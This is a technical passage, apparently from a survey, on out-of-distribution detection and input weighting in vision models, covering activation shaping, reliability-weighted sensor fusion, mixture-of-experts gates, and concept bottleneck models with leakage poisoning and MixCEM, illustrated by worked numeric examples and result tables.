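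Hsu and colleagues tested dropout, randomly removing 70% of individual features during training. This lowered an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 78.2%. The cosine version of Generalized ODIN reached 77.2% with the same dropout, which narrowed its gap with the ordinary classifier from 2.7 points to 1.0. Detection with *g* also improved, which suggests that *g* had been overfitting. But detection with the distance and cosine class terms got worse, probably because missing features distort the comparison with the class centres.

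### How trained gates fail

Regmi also tested the earlier methods, and the table gives their AUROCs. The OOD images for Aircraft and Cars show aircraft and car models missing from the training set. The OOD images for Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, share background cues with the training images. Those for the CIFAR datasets come from clearly different sources, such as textures and house numbers.

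| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 80.5% | 87.1% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 78.5% | 91.1% |
| Confidence branch | 41.9% | 62.2% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 63.8% | 93.3% |
| Generalized ODIN | 83.1% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 58.7% | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 82.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| VOS | 85.4% | 86.4% | 78.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 92.0% |
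| ASCOOD | 89.8% | 91.9% | 97.5% | 86.5% | 91.4% | 98.3% |

Every method except ASCOOD falls below MSP on at least one dataset, and ASCOOD's results come from its own developer. The confidence branch is worse than chance on Aircraft, so it usually gives unseen aircraft models more confidence than known ones. Its results also seem to depend on the training details and the test data. Hendrycks and colleagues used DeVries and Taylor's code with different OOD datasets, and on CIFAR-100 they measured 81.2% for the branch and 77.6% for MSP.

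A gate that stays open is fairly easy to notice on validation images, because it gives the classifier's mistakes almost the same weight as its correct answers. DeVries and Taylor found that misclassified images can replace OOD images when choosing a threshold. For a VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average of the two error rates (familiar images rejected and OOD images accepted) was 9.1% with a threshold chosen on real OOD images and 10.8% with one chosen on misclassified images. The threshold chosen on misclassified images was always stricter, so it rejected more familiar images.

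A gate that down-weights difficult but familiar inputs can look successful by the same test, since difficult inputs account for most of the mistakes. It does harm by also down-weighting the difficult inputs that the classifier gets right. In Waterbirds, a developer could check for this by comparing the average weight for correctly classified waterbirds on land with the average for those on water. A large difference would mean that the gate down-weights correct predictions because the setting is rare.

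Neither check shows whether the gate recognises only the outliers used to train it. Testing this requires at least one kind of outlier, and preferably several, that was not used in training. A gate can generalise very badly. On CelebA, for example, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 100%, so any threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the OOD images would also have flagged every familiar one.

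## Weighting individual features, sensors and sub-models

Rejecting a whole prediction discards good evidence along with bad. Weighting each sensor, sub-model or feature separately can avoid this. For example, a few misleading features may cause a classifier to give a confident wrong answer, and a system could reduce their influence while keeping the rest.

### Capping large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the feature vectors of ID and OOD images in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the average activation was nearly the same for every feature. On OOD images, some features had much higher averages, which can raise the logits and make the classifier overconfident. ReAct caps each activation at a threshold *c*, and the detector then computes its usual score, such as the energy, from the capped features.

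The ceiling *c* comes from ID data. The table gives ReAct's results with the energy score, averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Share of ID activations below the ceiling | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Sun and colleagues chose the 90% ceiling using images of random noise instead of the test data. Lower ceilings also reduce the activations that distinguish familiar images, and detection is worse with a 65% ceiling than with none.

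### Pruning and rescaling

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced activation shaping (ASH), which sets most of an image's activations to zero, starting with the smallest. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged, ASH-B sets them all to the same positive value, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and *s*₂ the sum afterwards. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, which multiplies every activation by the ASH-S factor and prunes none.

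Suppose a photograph has the features (5, 2, 1, 1, 1). The waterbird logit is 0.4 times the first feature plus 0.5 times each of the last three, and the landbird logit is 1.5 times the second feature. ReAct caps each feature at 2, and ASH removes the three smallest features. This removal reduces the sum of the features from 10 to 7, so the scaling factor for ASH-S and SCALE is exp(10/7) = 4.17.

| Method | Features | Waterbird logit | Landbird logit | Negative energy |
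|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2, 1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ReAct | (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| ASH-P | (5, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| ASH-S | (20.9, 8.3, 0, 0, 0) | 8.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| SCALE | (20.9, 8.3, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2) | 14.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |

ReAct and both versions of ASH change the predicted class from waterbird to landbird. On ImageNet, ASH-S with 90% pruning lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.0%. A system can avoid this loss by using the modified features only for the detection score and the original features to predict the class. Sun and colleagues suggest this for inputs that the detector accepts. The method then has no direct effect on the prediction, and the system still needs a gate.

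SCALE keeps the predicted class, at least when the last layer adds the same constant to every logit. But it widens the gap between the logits, which raises the probability of waterbird from 62% to 89%. With ReLU features, the scaling factor is at least *e* (about 2.7), so ASH-S and SCALE amplify the features they keep. Using their outputs as the final probabilities would make many predictions more confident, which is the opposite of down-weighting.

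ASH-B and ASH-S detected OOD inputs very well on the ResNet-50, with average FPR95s of 22.7% and 22.8% on the four OOD datasets used for ReAct. ASH-P did much worse, at 50.3%. Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the activations left after pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% pruned, FPR95 was 45.4%, still better than the unmodified energy score. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in which features are most active, not in their exact values.

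Xu and colleagues argue that pruning harms detection and that ASH works because of the scaling. Their proof assumes that ID activations have a higher mean relative to their standard deviation than OOD activations. The scaling factor then tends to be larger for ID images, which increases the difference in energy. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked this assumption on the four main OpenOOD set-ups and found that it failed in three. They also compared the methods on several architectures, with these AUROCs:

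| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, unmodified | 90.0% | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-S | 82.9% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 90.2% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

The ConvNeXt and the transformer can have negative activations, which break ASH-S's scaling rule. For the features (5, 2, −2, −3, −4), the sum is −2 before pruning and 7 afterwards. The scaling factor is therefore exp(−2/7) = 0.75, so ASH-S shrinks the activations it should amplify. Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, sorts an image's activations and replaces each with the average in-distribution activation of the same rank. It had the best AUROC in five of their eight dataset–network combinations.

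### Choosing features by gradient

Gu, Qiao and Li, in *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), select features by their influence on the predicted class:

1. Run the image through the classifier and find the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to each feature.
3. Set the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero.
4. Estimate the new logits from the gradients, without running the later layers again, and use their energy as the detection score.

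The procedure takes about twice as long as MSP. Gu and colleagues argue that an OOD image's high logit often comes from a few features, while an ID image's comes from many, so removing a few features lowers the OOD image's logit more.

The selection rule doesn't quite match this argument, because a feature's contribution to a logit is its gradient times its activation, but the method ranks features by gradient alone. In the five-feature example, the gradients of the waterbird logit are 0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first feature contributes 2.0 of the total 3.5, but the method would remove the last three before it. If the features feed directly into a linear last layer, the gradients are that layer's weights for the predicted class, so the method removes the same features from every image with that prediction.

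*Gradient Short-Circuit* nevertheless reports strong results on CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet and six OOD datasets, its average FPR95 was 23.2%, compared with 41.4% for ASH and 28.3% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.9%. The choice of features matters, since zeroing random features gave an FPR95 of 45.3% and zeroing those with the smallest gradients gave 62.2%. The method helped much less with near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, FPR95 was 82.4%, compared with 88.2% for energy.

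The ImageNet comparison is less convincing. In the ResNet-50 results, the rows for MSP, ODIN, energy and ReAct repeat the figures for MobileNetV2, and ASH is missing. The new method's FPR95 averages 24.9% over the four OOD datasets, which is better than the 31.4% that Sun and colleagues reported for ReAct on a ResNet-50 but worse than the 22.7% that Djurisic and colleagues reported for ASH-B. The CIFAR-100 result is also somewhat doubtful, because the paper gives both 23.2% and 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

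A network can also learn feature weights during training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Angular-Magnitude Likelihood and Targeted Feature Refinement*, Garg and Wang add attention modules to the last two of a ResNet-18's eight blocks. These modules multiply features by learned weights between 0 and 1. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the length of the feature vector as the score, the modules cut the average far-OOD FPR95 from 25.7% to 17.6%. Combining that length with the softmax confidence reduced it to 10.6%. The network learns the attention weights only from ordinary classification, so its training doesn't directly teach it to lower them for unfamiliar inputs.

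### Combining sensors by reliability

Suppose a car estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera and a radar. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂. If the camera has weight *w* and the radar 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*w*²*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*v*₂

This is smallest where its derivative, 2*wv*₁ − 2(1 − *w*)*v*₂, equals zero, which gives

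*w* = *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂) = (1/*v*₁) / (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂)

Each sensor's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. Two sensors with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than either sensor's variance.

The formula uses the variance the system assigns to each sensor, which may differ from the true variance. In the next table, the radar always reads 12 metres with a variance of 4.

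| Conditions | Camera reading | Stated camera variance | Camera weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 11 m | 1 | 0.8 | 11.2 m |
| Fog, stated variance unchanged | 20 m | 1 | 0.8 | 18.4 m |
| Fog, stated variance raised | 20 m | 36 | 0.1 | 12.8 m |

If the camera's stated variance stays at 1 in fog, the corrupted camera keeps its full weight. If its true variance is 36, the combined error has a variance of 0.64 × 36 + 0.04 × 4 = 23.2, compared with 4 for the radar alone, so the car would do better to use only the radar.

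*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (2023) proves that, for trained models, weights that vary with the input beat fixed weights when they are negatively correlated with each source's error. That correlation is hard to achieve on inputs unlike the training data. *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) trains each source's uncertainty estimate σ to match its prediction error, then weights the source in proportion to 1/σ. This makes σ informative about the kinds of error in the training data, but σ may not rise under new conditions, such as a kind of fog absent from that data.

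### Trusted multi-view classification

For classification, *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) combines sources by their Dirichlet evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes the method in three steps. Each source produces a Dirichlet distribution, the method turns this into a belief in each class plus an uncertainty, and a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory combines the results. The uncertainty is *u* = K/S, as in a single evidential network, and the belief bₖ in class *k* is its evidence divided by S (the total evidence plus K). These sum to one. For two sources, the rule is

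bₖ = (bₖ¹bₖ² + bₖ¹*u*² + bₖ²*u*¹) / (1 − C) and *u* = *u*¹*u*² / (1 − C)

The superscripts number the sources and are not powers. C is the conflict, the sum of the products of beliefs in different classes.

Suppose the first camera has 18 units of evidence for waterbird, which gives a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

| Evidence from second camera (waterbird, landbird) | Combined belief in waterbird | Combined belief in landbird | Combined uncertainty |
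|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0, 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0, 18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the second camera has no evidence and no influence, as desired for a blank image. In the last row, the cameras contradict each other, but the combined uncertainty is half that of either camera. Under this rule, the combined uncertainty can never exceed that of the more certain source, so a gate based on *u* would stay open during a severe conflict. The survey similarly criticises the theory for assuming consistent sources.

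The sources' uncertainties also need a common scale. If two sensors each have a true variance of 1 but one variance is estimated as 0.25, inverse-variance weighting gives that sensor a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) raises this problem in its title.

### What happens when a source is corrupted

*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives each source both a variance and a separate learned reliability, and weights it by reliability divided by variance. To test these weights, the researchers corrupted one source at a time without retraining the model. On Symile, a medical dataset, severe corruption of the laboratory results had these effects:

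| Measure | Clean | Severely corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reliability | 0.366 | 0.107 |
| Average variance | 2.98 | 5.85 |
| Reliability divided by variance, average | 0.140 | 0.027 |

If another source stayed at 0.140, the laboratory results' share of the weight would fall from 50% to about 16%. The higher variance alone would have lowered it only to about 34%.

The other sources responded less clearly. Corrupting the chest X-rays slightly raised their reliability but had a negligible effect on the final predictions. On HAIM, another dataset, severe corruption of the structured data lowered reliability only from 0.951 to 0.944. For time series and text, the variance rose but the reliability stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper warns against treating these reliability values as a universally calibrated measure of corruption.

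One remedy is to train the weights on corrupted examples. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) gives the model labels marking the corrupted sources in each training example. As with outlier exposure, the weights may not decrease when a source is corrupted in a way that training didn't include.

### The gate in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts contains several sub-models, called experts, and a gating network that weights their outputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a simple version with five small experts that share one set of features. The gate is a linear layer followed by a softmax over the experts, and the prediction is the weighted sum of their logits. Many larger models run only the experts with the highest weights. They then rescale those weights to sum to one, as *Towards Generalization-Oriented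 Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes. For example, if three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model keeps the top two, their weights become 0.625 and 0.375.

This gate is effectively another classifier, with experts in place of classes. It learns from ID data which expert suits each input, so it can assign the aeroplane to the waterbird expert with high confidence. Its weights also measure suitability rather than reliability. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates the difference in a small regression experiment where the experts' reliability changes partway through training. An ordinary gate ended with a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.073 for one that also tracked each expert's recent errors. But tracking errors requires the correct answers, which a deployed system rarely has for unfamiliar inputs.

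The gate's weights carry some information about how unfamiliar an input is. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026), shifted inputs made the weights more even. Using more experts on such inputs gave an accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for a fixed number of experts at the same average compute. As a detector, however, the full method reached an AUROC of only 66.8%. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites experiments in which uncertainty signals from a mixture of experts tended to be better calibrated under shift than those from ordinary deep ensembles.

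Another approach is to train the model so that a poor choice of expert does less damage. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) does this and tests it by replacing the gate's highest-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones. The loss rose 4.3% less than in an ordinary mixture.

Even a gate that ranks the experts perfectly gives no protection when all of them are unreliable, because its weights must sum to one. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) describes MoGU, a forecasting method that replaces the gating network with weights inversely proportional to each expert's predicted variance. Its weights for two experts are 0.8 and 0.2 whether their variances are 1 and 4 or 100 and 400.

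A fallback with a fixed variance would solve this problem, but only if the experts' stated variances rise on unfamiliar inputs. If the fallback's variance is 10, it gets 7% of the weight when two experts have variances of 1 and 4, and 89% when their variances rise to 100 and 400.

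## Concept-based models on unfamiliar inputs

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no agreed meaning, so a person who notices a wrong prediction can't tell which part of the model to correct. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts human-understandable concepts, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then predicts the label from them, so a person can correct a wrong concept and have the model recompute the label.

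Correcting a model's concepts by hand should help most on unfamiliar inputs, where the model makes the most mistakes. However, many of the more accurate concept models also predict the label from image information outside the concepts, and this information can make the prediction wrong even after a person has corrected every concept.

### Concepts, interventions and missing concepts

Suppose a CBM version of the bird classifier uses two concepts, "webbed feet" and "flat bill". It estimates a probability for each, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and computes a logit for waterbird:

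*z* = 6*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ − 3

The probability of waterbird is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). If long grass partly hides a mallard's feet, the model might give webbed feet a probability of 10% and a flat bill 80%. The logit is then −0.8, and the probability of waterbird is only 31%. A birdwatcher who can see the webbing can correct the model by setting *p*₁ to 1, which is called a concept intervention. This raises the logit to 4.6 and the probability of waterbird to 99%.

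Interventions can't help when the concepts leave out something the label depends on. A grebe is a waterbird, but it has lobed toes and a pointed bill, so neither concept applies to it, and neither applies to a crow. When both concept values are correct, the logit is −3 for each bird, so the model gives each a 5% probability of being a waterbird. No label predictor that uses only these two concepts can classify both birds correctly, so the task is concept-incomplete.

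The usual test is CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 concepts such as "black nape". *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* also uses a version with only 22 of these concepts, covering features such as bill length and breast colour. A plain CBM's accuracy was 71% with all 112 concepts and 56% with the 22. A classifier without concepts reached 71%, so the photographs contained useful information that the 22 concepts didn't capture.

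### Bypasses

Several designs recover the lost accuracy by letting image information reach the label predictor without going through the named concepts.

A Hybrid CBM adds extra units to the bottleneck and leaves their meaning unspecified. With one such unit *u*, the bird classifier's logit might become

*z* = 6*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 5*u* − 3

If training makes *u* close to 1 for waterbirds and close to 0 for landbirds, the grebe's logit rises to 2 and its probability of being a waterbird rises to 88%, while the crow's stays at 5%. No label specifies what *u* should represent, so *u* might respond to the grebe's long neck or to the lake behind it. In the experiment with 22 concepts, the Hybrid CBM had 50 extra units, so most of its bottleneck had no assigned meaning.

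A post-hoc CBM starts from a classifier already trained on the task. For each concept, it finds the direction in feature space that best separates images with the concept from images without it. A new linear layer then predicts the label from the image's position along these directions. The residual version adds another path from the features to the label, which adjusts the linear layer's output.

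A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For every image, it computes one vector *c*⁺ for the concept being present and another, *c*⁻, for its being absent, and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability:

*c* = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. With 16 numbers per vector, as in the CUB experiments, it receives 352 numbers for 22 concepts. Both *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ depend on the image, so the vector for "webbed feet" can also contain information about the neck or the background.

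The table gives label accuracy before any corrections. AwA2 has photographs of 50 animal species, with 85 concepts in the full version and 9 in the reduced one.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
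| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

With a bypass, removing most of the concepts cost at most about two percentage points. Without one, it cost between 11 and 20.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the label predictor receives information beyond the concepts' meaning. A bypass allows this by design, but a plain CBM can leak too. Suppose the bird classifier assigns "webbed feet" a probability of 99% for ducks and 93% for gulls. Both predictions are correct, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell ducks from gulls.

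Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else, so in the worst case a single unit could encode the whole input. They also warn that CEMs may amplify leakage because their representations hold more information. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that measuring how accurately a model predicts its concepts won't reveal the problem, since a correct prediction counts as a success whatever else the unit encodes.

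In a plain CBM whose units are probabilities, an intervention removes the leakage from the corrected concept, because the birdwatcher sets "webbed feet" to 1 for both ducks and gulls. Some CBMs pass the concept's logit to the label predictor instead of its probability. A probability of 1 would need an infinite logit, so interventions on these models usually set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and the 5th percentile if it is absent.

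Removing leakage can reduce accuracy. On the concept-incomplete tasks, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found that CBMs with logit units became less accurate as more concepts were corrected. The label predictor had probably come to rely on the extra information in the logits, which the corrections erased. Bypasses avoid this loss because the extra information remains available after a correction.

### Leakage poisoning

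The same persistence does harm when the leaked information is itself out-of-distribution. Suppose noise in a photograph of a mallard pushes the Hybrid CBM's extra unit *u* to −2, far outside its usual range of 0 to 1. The birdwatcher still recognises the bird's features and sets both concepts to 1. The logit is 6 + 2 − 10 − 3 = −5, so the model gives waterbird a probability of 0.7%. The plain CBM has no *u*, so its logit is 5 and it gives waterbird a probability of 99%.

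In a CEM, the harm comes through the concept vectors. Setting *p* to 1 replaces the mixed vector with *c*⁺, but the model computed *c*⁺ from the noisy image. If *c*⁺ for "webbed feet" is usually near (1, 0.3) and the noise changes it to (−0.5, 4), the label predictor receives (−0.5, 4) even after the correction. Its training included no such vector for webbed feet, so its output is unpredictable. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* introduced the term "leakage poisoning" for this failure.

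The paper tested it with a form of salt-and-pepper noise that sets random colour values to their maximum or minimum. The paper gives the share of affected values as at most 10% in one place and 0.1% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because a CEM still classified 24% of images correctly with 5% noise on the 22-concept task, and several models did much worse at the default level. The next table gives accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts available, as the researchers corrected a growing share of the concept groups, chosen at random. A group contains related concepts, such as all the wing colours.

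| Concept groups corrected | Plain CBM, clean | Plain CBM, noisy | Residual post-hoc CBM, clean | Residual post-hoc CBM, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 14% | 72% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 38% | 76% | 10% |
| 40% | 90% | 78% | 81% | 19% |
| 60% | 95% | 92% | 83% | 29% |
| 80% | 97% | 97% | 86% | 41% |
| All | 98% | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The plain CBM's two results must be equal in the last row because once a person has set every concept, nothing from the image reaches the label predictor, so noise can't affect the answer. The residual model still receives information from the image, and it got only half of the noisy photographs right even with every concept corrected.

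These two models differ in more than the residual path, so the post-hoc CBM without the residual is a closer comparison. With every concept corrected, it reached about 84% on both clean and noisy images. The residual path therefore added almost 5 points on clean images and subtracted more than 33 on noisy ones. That drop is much larger than the standard deviation of the residual model's noisy result across the three training runs, which was about 10 points.

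CEMs showed the same pattern on a concept-incomplete task, where accuracy with every concept corrected was significantly lower on noisy images than on clean ones. The paper also includes a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of a CEM's bottleneck, in which clean and noisy bird images formed separate groups both before and after the researchers corrected every concept. t-SNE can distort distances, so the drop in accuracy is the stronger evidence.

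The corrections in these experiments were easier to make than they would be in practice. CUB's concept labels come from a majority vote within each species, so every mallard has the same 112 labels. The simulated expert therefore supplies the typical value for the species, even if the photograph hides that part of the bird. A real expert looking at a noisy photograph would miss some concepts and misjudge others, so the plain CBM's 98% is optimistic. The residual model's 50% is more troubling, because it got that result even with what amounts to a complete description of the species.

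### Two requirements in tension

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* argues that a concept model should meet two requirements. Completeness-agnosticism means that its accuracy shouldn't depend on which concepts the annotators labeled. For example, a bird classifier trained with only "webbed feet" should be about as accurate as one trained with every relevant concept. Bounded intervenability means that accuracy after an intervention should never fall below the accuracy achievable from the corrected concepts alone.

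Suppose half of all birds in the data have webbed feet, 95% of those are waterbirds, and 80% of the rest are landbirds. The best rule that uses only this concept is right 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% of the time. Once a person has corrected the value of "webbed feet", the classifier should therefore be right at least 87.5% of the time, however noisy the photographs are.

The formal version is

E_test[P_model(*y* | *x*, *c*_S)] ≥ E_data[P(*y* | *c*_S)]

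Here S is any set of corrected concepts and *c*_S their values. The left side is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct label *y* on test images after the corrections. The right side is the same average, taken over the original data, for an ideal predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. In the example, the right side is 79%. The experiments instead compare accuracy, the share of correct answers, which would be 87.5% for the ideal predictor in the example.

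The definition requires the bound to hold on every possible test distribution, which no model could guarantee. If the test set contained only grebes, which are waterbirds, in photographs too noisy to make out, the corrected concept would indicate "landbird" every time. The bound is reasonable when the images have changed but the mix of concepts and labels has not, as in the noise experiment.

To estimate the bound, the researchers trained a small network to predict the label from the true concepts, hiding some at random so that it could handle any subset. Even without the network's estimate, the residual post-hoc CBM clearly breaks the bound on noisy CUB images. It reaches 50% with the same corrections that let the plain CBM reach 98% using only the corrected concepts. The plain CBM fails the other requirement because it loses almost 15 points when the number of concepts falls from 112 to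 22.

A bypass helps with missing concepts because it keeps supplying image information after an intervention, and it breaks the bound for the same reason. Breaking the bound is unavoidable only if the bypass has the same influence on every image. MixCEM's gates are based on the idea that the bypass could let through information from familiar images and block it from unfamiliar ones.

### GlanceNets

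*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) describes an earlier concept model that uses an OOD detector to refuse inputs rather than to weight them. The paper treats leakage as a consequence of distribution shift. During training, some properties of the images vary while others stay fixed. The concept units learn to represent the varying properties, but they may also respond to the fixed ones when those start to vary at test time.

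A GlanceNet has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the image from them. Some of the numbers represent concepts and determine the label, while the others serve only for reconstruction. Each class also has a prototype, the centre of a Gaussian distribution that the model learns for that class. A new image goes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes the image's concepts and other factors.
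2. The detector measures the distance from the image's representation to each prototype. If the distance exceeds the threshold for every class, it rejects the image.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image. If the reconstruction differs from the original by more than another threshold, the detector rejects the image.
4. If the image passes both tests, a linear layer predicts the label from the concepts.

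Marconato and colleagues illustrate the two tests with a model trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s. The model rejects a 3 because the digit's representation is far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the reconstruction is poor. The reconstruction test can catch some inputs that a distance test in feature space would miss. If the encoder gives an 8 almost the same representation as a 5, the decoder will produce something like a 5, and the test can detect the difference from the original image.

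The two thresholds were chosen to include 95% of the training examples. If each one separately excludes 5%, together they could reject up to 10% of familiar images.

The main test of leakage repeats an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues from 2021. The model learns the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those two digits alone. The researchers then see whether a classifier can use the two concepts to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. If the concepts meant only "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", they should be useless for that task. The measure of leakage is

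leakage = 2 × |accuracy − ½|

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The CBM had a leakage of about 28%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. A GlanceNet without its detector had about 30%. With the detector, leakage fell to about 2%, and the model rejected about 85% of the test images.

However, Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected image a random label. Random labels are right half the time on average, so every rejected image pulls the measure towards zero, and a detector that rejected everything would score a perfect 0%. If the detector had rejected 85% of the images at random and the concepts had leaked as much as before on the rest, leakage would still have fallen from 30% to 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%. The reported 2% corresponds to leakage of about 2% / 0.15 = 13% among the accepted images, or an accuracy of roughly 57%.

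Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the experiment scores refusals. The refusals were correct, since every test image showed a digit missing from the training set, and catching 85% of these images is a decent result for a detector. But the experiment doesn't show that GlanceNets learn concepts with less leakage, because without the detector they leaked slightly more than the CBM.

A second experiment used computer-generated shapes. The shape, size and rotation varied during training, while the position hardly changed. The test measured leakage, or how much the learned representation revealed about the position. Leakage was 80% for the CBM and 98% for the GlanceNet without its detector. With the detector it was negligible, because the model rejected almost all the test images.

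A detector of this kind has no effect on leakage in the images it accepts, including familiar ones. Once it rejects an image, a person can no longer intervene to correct the model's concept predictions. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* left GlanceNets out of its comparison for this reason. For example, a birdwatcher might still recognise the webbed feet and flat bill in a noisy photograph of a mallard, but could not use that knowledge to correct the model if the detector had rejected the photograph.

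## MixCEM: an uncertainty gate for each concept

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM) as a remedy for leakage poisoning. Like a concept embedding model (CEM), MixCEM represents each concept by a vector that can carry extra information about the image. This vector combines a fixed part, which is the same for every image, with a residual computed from the image. When the prediction of whether the concept is present is uncertain, a gate shrinks the residual so that the vector depends mostly on the fixed part.

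### From the image to the label

For each concept, MixCEM learns two global embeddings, c̄⁺ for the concept being present and c̄⁻ for its being absent. On most tasks each is a list of 16 numbers, and after training they no longer change. A prediction takes six steps:

1. An image network, usually a ResNet-18, turns the image into a feature vector *h*.
2. For each concept, two linear layers compute the residuals *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ from *h*.
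3. The model adds the full residuals to the global embeddings, and a linear layer with a sigmoid turns the result into *p*, the probability that the concept is present.
4. The gate is *g* = 1 − H(*p*), with the entropy H in bits. It scales the residuals, which gives *c*⁺ = c̄⁺ + *g r*⁺ and *c*⁻ = c̄⁻ + *g r*⁻.
5. The model mixes the two vectors as a CEM does, *c* = *p c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻.
6. A linear label predictor computes the class logits from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

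The gate falls quickly as the concept becomes less certain. It is 0.71 when the concept's probability is 95%, 0.28 at 80% and 0.03 at 60%. It is also 0.71 at 5%, because a concept that is almost certainly absent has the same entropy as one that is almost certainly present.

In the earlier example of a poisoned CEM, the vector for "webbed feet" was usually near (1, 0.3), and noise in the photograph changed it to (−0.5, 4). In MixCEM, c̄⁺ would be (1, 0.3) and the noise would produce a residual of (−1.5, 3.7). If the noise also lowers the concept's probability to 60%, the gate lets through 3% of the residual and *c*⁺ is (0.96, 0.41), close to what the label predictor received in training. If the probability stays at 95%, the gate lets through most of the residual and *c*⁺ is (−0.07, 2.94), still far from what the label predictor received in training.

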